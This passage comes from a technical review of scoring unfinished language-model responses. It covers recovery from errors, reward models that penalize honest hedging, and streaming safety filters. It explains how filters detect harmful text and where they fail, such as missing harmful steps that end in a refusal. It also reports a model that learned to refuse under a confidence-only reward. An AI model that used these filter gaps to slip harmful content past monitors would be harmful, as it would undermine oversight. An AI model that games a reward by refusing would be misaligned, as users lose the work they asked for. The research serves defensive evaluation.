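Nobody could have known this at the second step. Another response might have the same first two steps and never recover, and a scorer that reads only the prefix has to give both the same score. Subhnil and colleagues prove that, in general, no function of the prefix can return V*ₜ exactly if later text could still change it. A scorer can only estimate the chance that a response will recover.

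The failures of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, fell into three types. In a capability gap, the value was never above 0.1. In a near miss, it was still above 0.1 at the last point checked. The rest were recoverable at first but became unrecoverable partway through. Capability gaps were the most common type, and fewer than half of the failures had ever been recoverable.

Responses that became unrecoverable partway usually did so late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. A system that stopped these responses early would often have stopped them while they still had some chance of success.

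Subhnil and colleagues then trained probes, small models that read another model's internal activity. One probe estimated the chance that the final answer would be correct. For completed but incorrect responses by the 8-billion-parameter model, the estimate was below 0.5 for 53% of the near misses but only 19% of the responses that were lost partway. A monitor that flagged responses below 0.5 would therefore intervene more often when the model could still have recovered. One possible explanation is that the model has settled on a wrong answer in a lost response but is still undecided in a near miss, though the study didn't test this.

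A second probe used the same internal activity but was trained on rollouts, and it gave lost responses lower scores than near misses. The two probes also differed in other ways, so the rollout labels may not fully explain the better ordering. The result is still evidence that the first probe's mistake can be avoided.

Finding the exact step where a response was lost was harder. The researchers compared probes trained to do this with a rule that ignores the content and always guesses the same fraction of the way through the response. A single probe never beat this rule in ten runs with the smaller model, tested on 2,289 lost responses. Averaging five probes beat it under one of two training settings, so the internal activity probably contains some information about the location. Better data might improve the result, because the labels came from only 4 to 16 rollouts per point and the researchers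 had read the final step's activity from too early a position in about half the responses.

### Recognizing a recovery on video

All these language-model studies used small models, so a larger one might recognize recoveries more easily. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a robotics benchmark, offers some evidence. It tested current large models on videos of two-armed robots carrying out 35 tasks, 15 in simulation and 20 in the real world. Given the instructions and camera images, the models estimated how far the task had progressed.

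The benchmark contains three matched versions of the same failure. In the first, the robot continues without fixing its error, in the second it fixes the error, and in the third it tries to fix it and fails. The score should fall when the error occurs and rise while the robot is trying to correct it. Once the outcome is visible, the score should keep rising if the correction worked and fall if it didn't. A model gets credit for a video only if all the required changes go in the right direction.

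The failure-and-recovery score below combines this test with one for locating the start of an error, and it can be negative. The progress score measures whether a model's estimates follow the task forward, and backward when the video is reversed. Flora was built to grade robot tasks, and the other three are general models.

| Model | Following progress | Failure and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Flora | 81.44 | 15.60 |
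| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.97 | 12.77 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.15 | 4.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.86 | −2.17 |

Among models given no task-specific examples, the best score for failure and recovery was only 15.60. GPT-6.1 Sol followed ordinary progress very well but was much worse at handling failure and recovery. A developer who tested a scorer only on successful runs, or on how well its scores rise over time, would miss this weakness.

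The expected pattern describes progress on the task, which can differ from the chance of success. If a robot almost always fixes a certain error, its exact chance of success would barely fall when the error occurs and barely rise during the repair. This difference could explain part of a low score, but probably not most of it, because the general models were asked to estimate progress. Video also differs from text, so a model that misjudges a robot's grip may still recognize a corrected equation. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that scale alone has solved the problem. The older PRMs that accepted fewer corrected solutions than error-free ones had a similar weakness in mathematics.

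### Rare detours and hard problems

This evidence could mean that detours are rare and mostly just use extra computation. Large dips in value can't be common on problems that a model usually solves. Thinking helped mainly by making success likely from the start, and fresh attempts could usually match what a long prefix had achieved. If so, a search that discards a good response would lose little more than some tokens, which fits the good average results of several pruning methods.

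This is convincing for a single discarded response, but much less so for a scorer that makes the same mistake every time. Bulut's fresh attempts were free to take any route. In the running example, a search that happens to drop one response opening with T can start again, and the new attempt will open with T half the time. If the judge rejects T whenever it appears, new attempts will not help, and training on the judge's scores has the same effect.

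Some evidence supports the second reading, that detours matter mainly on hard problems. Du and colleagues found at least one consequential step in nearly every response to the hardest competition problems, but in fewer responses to easy ones. Ministral's fresh attempts solved none of one group of problems with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192. The extra tokens helped, though Bulut didn't measure how many went to wrong ideas and repairs. Gemma hardly improved with more tokens, so on some hard problems neither more tokens nor a second attempt is enough.

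There is little direct evidence for this second reading, because the studies have the least data on the cases where it would apply most. They excluded very long responses, yielded few conclusions from problems the models didn't solve, and tested models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, nearly always on mathematics. Bulut suggests repeating the restart test on a large reasoning model, which would show whether prefixes hold more irreplaceable value in such a model.

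For now, it seems reasonable to believe that deep dips in value are uncommon and that losing one good response usually does little harm. But these findings don't show that it is safe to penalize text that looks like a detour. The harm from that depends on how the penalty changes the model, which rollouts from an unchanged model can't measure.

None of these studies tested how scoring unfinished responses during training affects a model's ability to recover from a wrong idea. To test this, researchers would train several copies of one model on the same problems with the same amount of computation. One copy would receive only outcome rewards, another would also receive scores for correctness so far, and a third would receive estimates of value from its own rollouts. Existing comparisons of this kind measure accuracy, response length and the use of reflective phrases, but this one would measure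 recovery. The researchers would collect unfinished responses containing a wrong idea from the original model, have every copy continue from the same ones, and count how many reach the right answer. If each copy continued about 800 of them, recovery rates of 50% and 45% would differ by two standard errors.

They would also need to let each copy write freely on hard problems. A model that recovers less often may be making fewer mistakes, in which case the early scores did no harm. If it also solves fewer of the hard problems, even with many attempts, the early scores have probably removed detours that it needed.

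## Honest hedging: whether the penalty comes from the timing or from the reward

A hedge often comes before the answer it qualifies. When a response opens with "I'm not entirely sure, but", an early score reflects the doubt but not whether the answer is right. If the penalty comes only from this timing, waiting for the answer removes it. But the scorer may also give hedged answers lower scores when they are complete, and waiting doesn't fix that.

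Three faults could each give an honest hedge the same low score. The final reward may give the hedge no credit. A scorer trained on other writers' text may have learned that writers who hedge often don't know the answer, and so treat the hedge as if it made the answer worse. Or the scorer may lower the score for doubt only until the answer appears.

### Five reward models that prefer a confident mistake

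The most detailed test is in *One Bias After Another*, which compares "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" with "The answer is X". It used multiple-choice questions from four datasets and five reward models, four of them recent and one, DeBERTa, older. The paper also sets out how an unbiased reward model that knows the subject should rank the possible answers, from best to worst:

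1. Right and direct
2. Right and hedged
3. Wrong and hedged
4. Wrong and direct

A penalty for hedging a right answer is legitimate if the hedged answer still scores higher than every wrong one. Hedging a wrong answer should raise its score.

All five models instead preferred the direct version of a wrong answer. The percentages below are simple averages over the four datasets, and "corrected" refers to a repair the paper tested.

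| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Same, corrected | Prefers the hedged version of a wrong answer | Same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 points | 34% | 46% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 points | 5% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 points | 13% | 64% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 points | 26% | 70% |
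| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 points | 5% | 60% |

The losses in the first column average 22.6 points, the drop mentioned earlier. On grade-school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B ranked a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The one clear exception in the individual datasets was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, where the model ranked the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

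The repair works inside the reward model. Just before the model computes its score, it represents the response as a list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over direct ones, and scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed the part of h that lies along p:

h − (p · h) p

This nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy, and average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. When a corrected model could tell the right answer from the wrong one, it still preferred the direct version of the right answer in 55% to 77% of cases, but it usually preferred the hedged version when it couldn't. The paper did not train a language model on the corrected scores, so it remains unclear whether such a model would hedge more honestly.

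### What the 2024 studies found and what has held up

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) had found the same bias in AI judges. Its benchmark, EMBER, adds hedges or confident phrases to answers without changing their content. In one part, the judge sees a reference answer and only has to decide whether the response matches it. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form and 47.8% with hedges added. For the larger Llama-3-70B, the share fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges based their verdicts on correctness and showed no such bias.

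Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the source of the bias in the data used to train reward models. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Models trained on human preferences also used more confident phrases than hedges, while their base versions did the opposite. The raters chose the response they preferred, whereas EMBER's human judges checked answers for correctness. This difference may explain why only the raters seemed to mind hedges.

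The 2026 results confirm that the bias persists in newer reward models. The results for AI judges are more mixed. In a pilot for *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (2026), a judge that graded answers one at a time seemed to penalize hedges heavily. After the researchers repaired faulty multilingual templates, the penalty largely disappeared and the judge's accuracy was 99.8%. But when the judge had to choose between two equally correct answers, it picked the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases.

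Preferring the direct version of a correct answer is reasonable, but even a slight preference can have a large effect in training. When a group's answers are otherwise equally good, GRPO magnifies the difference in reward, as it did with the small length penalty described earlier. If that happens on every question the model can answer, the model will learn to stop hedging, and it may also stop hedging on questions it can't answer.

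### When the reward gives doubt no credit

Under a 0/1 outcome reward, declining to answer scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average. Hedging doesn't change the reward, because the verifier checks only the answer.

One remedy is to give +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

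p − λ(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with λ = 3 and 90% with λ = 9.

This rule rewards a model for knowing when to decline, but it still gives "X" and "I'm not sure, but X" the same score. To make hedging worthwhile, the reward has to lower the stakes of a hedged answer, as in this invented example:

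| Response | If right | If wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | +1 | −3 | 4p − 3 |
| Hedged answer | +0.5 | −0.5 | p − 0.5 |
| Declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model now does best by declining when p is below 50%, hedging when p is between 50% and about 83%, and answering directly when p is higher. The four rewards for answering also follow the ranking that *One Bias After Another* recommends.

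Suppose p is 0.70 however the model words its answer. A hedged opening then has a value of +0.20 and a direct one −0.20, so an exact early score is higher for the hedged opening even before the answer appears.

The reward models in the 2026 test instead, roughly speaking, penalize a hedge whether the answer is right or wrong. If the deduction is always 0.1, the direct answer scores 0.1 higher at every level of confidence, so the model never has a reason to hedge. The exact value of a hedged opening is then also 0.1 lower. The early scorer is accurately predicting a flawed reward, and waiting for the finished response would not remove the penalty.

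### When the scorer learns from other writers

A scorer can also penalize hedges when the reward depends only on correctness. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and its wording has no effect on whether it is right:

| Questions | Answers that are right | Answers that open with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 10% |
| Hard | 30% | 60% |

Across all questions, 39% of the hedged answers are right, compared with 72% of the direct ones. A scorer that can't estimate how hard a question is will therefore predict correctness better if it uses the hedge as a clue. But when it compares a hedged and a direct opening to the same question, it will score the hedged one 0.33 lower, even though both are equally likely to lead to a right answer. Training on those scores would remove the hedges and leave accuracy at 60%.

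Hedges in real responses do carry such information. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) sorted the answers of two models by their wording:

| Wording | Right, Qwen | Right, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
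| No such wording | 58.7% | 61.1% |

A scorer that lowers its estimate at "not sure" is therefore responding to a real pattern. Looking for hedges would be a poor way to catch mistakes, though, because 75.3% of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* had no hedge.

The pattern also varies from one writer and task to another. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) measured how confident 13 models were when they used each hedge, judging confidence by how consistently a model answered the same question over repeated attempts. A model's average confidence when it used a hedge on one set of questions predicted its confidence when it used that hedge elsewhere, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 on similar questions and 0.12 to 0.29 on different tasks. A scorer therefore can't learn one meaning for "perhaps" and apply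 it everywhere.

Exact value on the model's own samples avoids this mistake for two reasons. First, rollouts from a hedged opening and from a direct one start from the same question, so the difficulty is the same for both. Second, in a language model with fixed weights and settings, each token depends only on the prefix and chance, so nothing outside the text can influence both the hedge and the answer. When a person writes "I'm not sure", ignorance that the reader can't see may have caused both the hedge and a later error. With the model, researchers can insert the hedge themselves and let the model continue, and the results are the same on average as when the model wrote it.

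Rollouts therefore measure how the hedge affects the rest of the response. The hedge might lead the model to check its work or to settle for a vague answer. In the example above, it does neither, so its advantage is zero on both easy and hard questions.

A trained scorer only approximates that value. Even if all its training data comes from the right model, it can use hedges as a sign of difficulty, as in the example. This risk is realistic, since Bulut found that early predictors of success mostly detected hard problems. A developer can check for it by comparing the scorer's ranking of hedged and direct openings with the results of rollouts from the same question.

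### Whether timing adds a penalty of its own

The reward models in *One Bias After Another* and the judges in EMBER all scored finished responses. These tests show that honest hedging can be penalized without early scoring, but they can't show whether early scoring makes the penalty larger.

To find out, we can split the early penalty into two parts. Take the score that a scorer gives to an opening alone, and compare it with the average score it gives to finished responses that start that way. These numbers are invented:

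| Opening | Score of the opening alone | Average score of finished responses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hedged | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The early gap is 0.30. Half of it, 0.15, remains when the responses are finished, so waiting wouldn't remove that part. The other half is due to timing, because the scorer initially underestimates the final scores it will give the hedged responses.

The closest published evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who had a reward model score responses to questions about capital cities. By their description, each response contained only an opening such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. This same DeBERTa model lost the least accuracy in the 2026 test of finished answers, which could mean that it penalizes hedges most when no answer follows.

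But other explanations fit too. DeBERTa chose the right answer only about half the time even without hedges, so it had little accuracy to lose. Rashid and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on finished responses may give arbitrary scores to prefixes. Plain openings also outscored confident ones by 3.21 points, more than half of the 5.88-point gap between plain and hedged openings, and doubt can't explain that part. People who saw only the openings, by contrast, relied on plain and confident ones almost equally (86% and 89% of the time) and on hedged ones about 10% of the time.

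PRMs are the scorers developers most often use before a response ends. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) added confident phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition" to the steps of mathematical solutions and scored them with five PRMs. The correlation between score and correctness fell by no more than 0.02. For Math-Shepherd, the drop was about the same as for neutral filler. This suggests that confident phrases have little influence on these PRMs, but the study didn't test hedges, and it compared scores for whole solutions.

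*One Bias After Another* also tested adding a label after the answer: "confidence: low", "medium" or "high". Before any correction, the correlation between the label each reward model preferred and whether that model had picked the right answer ranged from 0.001 to 0.350. The models therefore handled doubt poorly at the end of a response too. But the labels were worded differently from the opening hedges, so comparing the two results can't show the effect of position.

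No published study appears to have scored the same answer with the same hedge first and then last. Such a test would be simple to run. For each question, researchers would write these four responses, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one:

- "The answer is X."
- "I'm not entirely sure, but the answer is X."
- "The answer is X, but I'm not entirely sure."
- "To answer your question, the answer is X."

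The researchers would score every response after each token. The last version, which opens with a neutral phrase, controls for the delay before the answer, since any opening phrase postpones it. If the two hedged versions end with the same low score, the scorer penalizes hedging wherever it appears. If the score dips after an opening hedge, dips less after the neutral phrase and recovers once X appears, scoring early adds a separate penalty. The researchers would also need rollouts from each opening, because a model may give a different answer after a hedge. Running the test on a reward model, a PRM and a value model trained on the writer's own samples would show which kinds of scorer have the problem.

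### Whether hedging survives training

Most recent work on honest uncertainty rewards stated probabilities, which are easier to check than phrases. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning makes models' confidence less accurate. It adds a penalty called the Brier score to the outcome reward. If R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the confidence that the model states after answering, the reward is

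R − (s − R)²

A model that is right with probability p gets the highest average reward, p², by stating a confidence of s = p. If it always states 100%, it averages 2p − 1. Stating p instead therefore adds (1 − p)² to the average reward, which is 0.09 at p = 0.70 and 0.49 at p = 0.30. The model also has no reason to fail on purpose, because p² rises with p.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, moved the statement of confidence to the start, where an opening hedge would be. Their method samples a group of responses to each question and gives the confidence statement the reward

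−(s − p̂)²

where p̂ is the share of the group that answered correctly. This share is a rollout estimate of the prompt's value. The tokens that state the confidence receive credit only from this reward, and the answer tokens receive credit only for correctness. The model therefore expresses its doubt first, but nobody scores the doubt until the answers are in.

The method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.52 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.58 to 0.26 on factual questions, although all the training was on mathematics. Training on accuracy alone left the gaps at 0.46 and 0.58. However, the model solved slightly fewer mathematics problems with the method, 47.9% compared with 50% to 52% after training on accuracy alone.

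Rewarding confidence without also rewarding correct answers taught a model to refuse. Li and colleagues first trained the model for accuracy and then only for confidence. When asked to find x so that two vectors would be parallel, it stated a confidence of 0.003 and requested more context. Under the reward formula, a model that never answers can earn almost the maximum reward by stating a confidence near zero, because its success rate is zero.

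Li and colleagues also compared their early statements with confidence that a model stated after answering, trained with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The figures are AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones:

| Questions | Confidence first | Confidence after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Code | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Factual | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Early doubt was less informative in mathematics, where working through a problem shows how hard it is, but slightly more informative elsewhere. A scorer that ignored opening hedges would therefore lose useful information.

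Separate credit had mixed effects. Mathematics accuracy was higher with a single combined reward for the whole response (52.8%) than with separate credit (49.9%), but on code the combined reward produced confidence estimates that were barely better than guessing (AUROC 0.52). *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also gives separate credit to the answer and to the model's written analysis of its confidence. These methods may have succeeded where the process rewards for honest deduction failed because they check a stated number against actual results, without anyone judging whether a passage of reasoning is good.

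*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings back a threshold for declining to answer. For a chosen risk, it finds the confidence level that separates the answers a system would accept from those it would withhold. Training then rewards right answers for being above that level and wrong answers for being below it.

There is less evidence about hedges in ordinary words. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trains models to match their wording to their confidence. It sorts hedges into narrow bands based on people's ratings of how confident they sound, then has a model rewrite answers with phrases from the right band. Training can then check each hedge against a target, much as it can with a stated probability. But further training of the same model with one of the reward models from the 2026 test is likely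 to remove the hedges again.

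## Late refusals and filters that read along

A wrong idea does no harm if the model drops it before the answer, and neither does an opening hedge if the answer is right. But when a user reads a response as the model writes it, a refusal in the third sentence can't undo what the user learned from harmful text in the second. The outcome then depends on what has already appeared as well as on how the response ends.

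Some late refusals are harmless because the user learns nothing dangerous before the model declines. For example, the model may restate a dangerous request first, or consider it at length in reasoning that the user never sees. But if the model declines halfway through writing out a dangerous procedure, the user already has the first half.

### Two judges that disagree

Suppose a user asks how to make a dangerous compound. Response A says the work would need a specialized laboratory, warns of the danger and declines. Response B opens with the same sentence, gives the first real steps and then declines. After each sentence, a judge rates how harmful the text looks from 0 to 1. The ratings are invented.

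| Text so far | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| First two sentences | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Whole response | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a rule that uses only the rating of the whole text passes both responses, while a rule that uses the worst prefix blocks both. The whole-text rule wrongly passes B because B ends in a refusal, although the user already has the first steps. The worst-prefix rule wrongly blocks A because A's first sentence sounded like the start of an answer.

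The two rules would agree if the rating measured how much harmful information the response had revealed so far. A would stay near 0, while B would rise to 0.9 at the second sentence and remain there. Like the permanent error labels discussed earlier, this rating can never fall. Those labels wrongly penalized a model that repaired its reasoning, but a permanent rating is accurate here because later text can't undo the disclosure.

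Some rules for judging finished responses already consider more than whether the response contains a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested harmful content as compliance, because the model produced the material. By the same reasoning, B would count as at least partial compliance. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats a refusal as an intermediate signal and separately scores how far the response legitimizes harm and how far it enables it.

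Tests of streaming filters tend to use the worst prefix. In *NExT-Guard* (2026), for instance, a response counts as unsafe if the filter triggers at any time. This gives a filter many chances to be wrong about a safe response. If each of n checks has an independent probability f of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At f = 1%, this is 15% for 16 checks and 80% for 160. Real errors cluster, so the increase is smaller in practice, but it is why many filters wait for more than one alarm. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a filter from the developers of the Qwen models, stops a response only after two unsafe tokens in a row. This prevents an isolated error from stopping a response, but the filter would still stop response A if the whole first sentence looked unsafe.

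### Finding the point where a response becomes unsafe

Qwen3Guard-Stream uses *boundary detection*, which looks for the first prefix that is already unsafe. Its training data needs a label for every token, and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers produced those labels from responses that already had an overall label of unsafe or controversial:

1. Several language models continue the response from each token.
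2. A filter for finished responses judges the results, and the token passes to the next step if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial.
3. A large language model reads only the text so far and decides whether it is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next.
4. The first token that meets both conditions becomes the boundary. That token and every later one get the response's overall label, and the earlier tokens count as safe.

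The developers chose 85% because it agreed well with human judgments in pilot experiments. They added the third step because rollouts can make a harmless token look dangerous when the models generating them would have produced harmful text anyway.

If response B has an overall label of unsafe, its closing refusal gets that label too, which is correct for text that a user has seen. But the search for a boundary begins only if the overall label is unsafe or controversial. If the judge labeled the whole response safe because of the refusal at the end, the search would never run and the method would miss the harmful sentence in the middle.

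### Forecasting harm

Kavumba and colleagues instead train their filter, StreamGuard, to forecast the harm of likely continuations. For a prompt x and the first t tokens of a response, its target is

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = E[O(x, y₁…yₜ, continuation)]

Here O is a judge that scores a completed response from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and E averages over likely continuations. This is the value of a prefix, with harm in place of reward.

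The training target for each prefix is the average score of 16 rollouts, four from each of two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models. The finished-response version of Qwen3Guard scores the rollouts. For the last token, the target is the known label of the actual response. Because each score is 0 or 1, the standard error of an average is at most about 0.125, so the targets are rough but usable.

An invented example shows how the two designs label the same harmful response. The last column shows a simpler method that copies the final label to every earlier token.

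| Text so far | Harmful rollouts | Boundary label | Forecast | Copied label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 3 of 16 | Safe | 0.19 | Unsafe |
| "To make this compound, you would first need" | 14 of 16 | Safe | 0.88 | Unsafe |
| The same, followed by the first real steps | 16 of 16 | Unsafe | 1.00 | Unsafe |

The designs differ in the second row. More than 85% of the rollouts are harmful, but the text contains nothing harmful yet, so the boundary label is "safe". A forecasting filter with a threshold of 0.5 would stop there, before the user has seen any of the steps. It would also stop the two rollouts in 16 that ended safely, perhaps with a refusal.

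Copying the final label marks even "To" as unsafe. Kavumba and colleagues object that this teaches a filter to treat ordinary opening words as harmful whenever they occur in a harmful response. The error comes from having too few examples. If the training data contained all 16 continuations of "To", the copied labels would average 0.19, the same as the forecast. Like the preference datasets discussed earlier, safety datasets usually contain too few responses to each prompt for the labels to average out this way.

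The forecast can only be as accurate as the judge O. If O gives response B a low score because it ends in a refusal, the forecast may fall after B's second sentence, when the model seems about to decline, even though the harm has already happened. A filter for text that users see as it is written therefore needs a judge that counts everything the user would have read.

### How much forecasting helps

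Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with the stricter setting of Qwen3Guard-Stream at 8 billion parameters. They measured timing on 813 unsafe responses in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence, and counted an intervention as on time if it came by the end of that sentence. The last row comes from the separate test on benign responses described earlier.

| Result | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
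|---|---|---|
| Stopped on time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Stopped late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Never stopped | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Benign responses wrongly stopped | 4.5% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard missed fewer harmful responses with no visible increase in false alarms. The two filters also differed in their underlying models and training data, so forecasting may not explain the whole gain. In a closer comparison, where both designs used Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters, the forecasting filter was on time in 92.3% of cases and the boundary filter in 88.3%. Their false-alarm rates were 7.2% and 7.1%, respectively. This makes it more likely that forecasting itself helped.

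These results provide almost no evidence about late refusals. Every response in the timing test is unsafe, and the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of them. An intervention before that sentence also counts as on time, so a filter that stopped every response after two tokens would score 100%. Such a filter would fail the test of benign responses, but that test targets misleading vocabulary. The paper doesn't report separate results for responses that begin to comply and then decline.

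The choice of rollout models also affects the forecast, and Kavumba and colleagues warn against using models that refuse too much. If a chatbot's model would continue an opening harmfully 60% of the time but the rollout models almost always turn to a refusal, training teaches the filter to rate the opening as safe and let the chatbot continue. StreamGuard was on time in 85.9% of cases when all the rollouts came from one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 93.8% when they came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The Qwen model may have refused more often, though these figures alone can't confirm it.

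The opposite mismatch penalizes late refusals. If the rollout models rarely refuse partway through a response but the chatbot usually does, the filter will stop many responses that would have ended safely. This is another case of the completer problem, which is hard to avoid in a filter meant to work with many models.

Averaging the rollouts matters too. One version used the most harmful score among the 16 rollouts as its target. Like the hard labels described earlier, this target depends on a single rollout, so it marks many openings as dangerous even though they usually end in a refusal. That version intervened on time in 95.1% of cases but wrongly stopped 6.8% of benign responses. Using the least harmful score instead lowered false alarms to 4.1% and on-time interventions to 82.5%.

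### How long to wait

A filter can also wait for more evidence before it acts. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, use a rule they call delay-k, which stops a response once k of its tokens have looked harmful:

Σⱼ 1[cⱼ ≥ θ] ≥ k

Here cⱼ is the harm score of token j, θ is a threshold, and the sum counts the tokens so far whose scores reach θ. As k increased, precision (the share of stopped responses that were harmful) rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall (the share of harmful responses that the filter stopped) fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. On average, the filter needed only the first 18% of a response's tokens.

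The count never goes down, so a late refusal gets through only if the model declines before the kth alarm. The training data also leaves out the hardest cases. Li and colleagues assume that harmful tokens occur only in harmful responses, so they kept a benign response only if every sentence in it was benign. This rule could easily have removed late refusals, which can be benign overall but contain a sentence marked harmful. Of 29,564 benign responses, 16,245 remained in the final dataset.

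Checking whole sentences avoids judging half-finished phrases. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds each piece of text in a buffer and checks it before showing it to the user, while the model writes the next piece. The filter caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, averaged over five benchmarks, and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point.

SentGuard has a third label, "uncertain", for text with signs of risk but not enough evidence to call it unsafe. The opening of response A would fit this label. An operator can stop such text at once or let it continue, which gives the model a chance to decline. The published streaming results use the stricter setting, which treats "uncertain" as unsafe.

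The buffer adds little delay. In a simulation by Yu and colleagues, the average response had 16 pieces of about 10 tokens, split at commas and sentence ends, and each check took 36 milliseconds. At writing speeds up to 160 tokens per second, the checks added only 36 milliseconds to the whole response, because all but the last ran while the model was writing.

A longer buffer would let the system catch more late refusals before the user sees the text that precedes them. Holding back 50 tokens would delay the start of a response by 2.5 seconds at 20 tokens per second, but by only about 0.3 seconds at 160. If the model declined within those 50 tokens, the system could discard the harmful part and show only the refusal. Yu and colleagues note that their buffer reduces exposure but can't eliminate it, since a later check may find harm in text the user already has.

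*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) shows that a filter that stops harmful answers very early can also interrupt benign ones. The filter, ResponseGuard, rereads the response after each sentence and stops it when the estimated probability of harm reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, at a median of 7% of their length, and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. It also interrupted 28.5% of benign answers.

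If one answer in 100 were harmful, those rates would mean that about 97% of the interrupted answers were benign. Ordinary conversations are probably easier to judge than this benchmark, so the real share should be lower. Na explains the early stops by noting that harmful answers commit to their content in the first sentence or two. That agrees with the 91% figure from the StreamGuard test, but it describes answers that turned out to be harmful, so it doesn't show that most answers with an alarming opening go on to do harm.

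### Using a forecast to cancel an alarm

StreamGuard uses its forecast to stop responses sooner, while *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses one to avoid stopping them unnecessarily. Its example is a filter that blocks a response at the word "overdose" even though the response is about preventing one. When a fast filter flags a response, a second check predicts what the rest will contain and reasons about the whole. The system stops the response only if both checks find it unsafe.

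With GPT-4o writing the responses, this lowered the average rate of wrongly blocked responses across four benchmarks from 28.37% to 7.20%. Without the second check, the rate was 28.71%, so nearly all the improvement came from that check. A filter of the same size that waited for the complete response still wrongly blocked 17.09%, which suggests that some of the original errors came from poor classification as well as from blocking too early.

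This arrangement could help with response A, whose first sentence might set off the fast filter. But the model keeps writing while the second check runs. Unless the system holds that text back, the user may read harmful sentences before the check confirms the alarm.

How readily a filter should stop a response depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the response will do harm if it continues, h the cost of that harm, and c the cost of stopping a response that would have stayed safe. Stopping is better when

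p > c / (c + h)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If letting harm through is 19 times as bad, it is 5%. The loss c from stopping a response is close to zero if the response was about to refuse, but large if it was an answer like the one the nurse needed in the earlier example. A filter often can't tell these cases apart when it decides, so it has to use an average value of c.

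### The test that is missing

Newer benchmarks still concentrate on responses that turn harmful. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) builds one from responses that change from safe to unsafe and responses that are safe throughout. One group contains refusals of unsafe requests, and another harmless openings with harmless continuations. Either could include responses like A, but neither tests them separately. *Kelp* (2025) has each model it protects write new responses to a large set of prompts. Those should include any late refusals the model naturally writes, but an overall score wouldn't show how the filter handled them.

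No published benchmark appears to test separately whether a filter can handle responses that begin to comply and then decline. Researchers could build one by writing three endings for each opening: a refusal, a safe general answer and a harmful answer. Half of the openings would only sound cooperative, like the first sentence of A, and half would already reveal something harmful, like the first two sentences of B. Each version would also need a copy in which the opening is private reasoning.

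For the harmless openings, researchers would mainly measure how often the filter stopped a response that was going to decline. With about 220 such responses per filter, rates of 5% and 10% would differ by two standard errors. For the harmful openings, they would mainly measure how much harmful text got through before the filter acted, however the response ended. A filter that stops a response during a shared opening has to treat all its endings alike, so researchers would also need to measure how often the protected model goes on to decline.

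### Training a model to turn back

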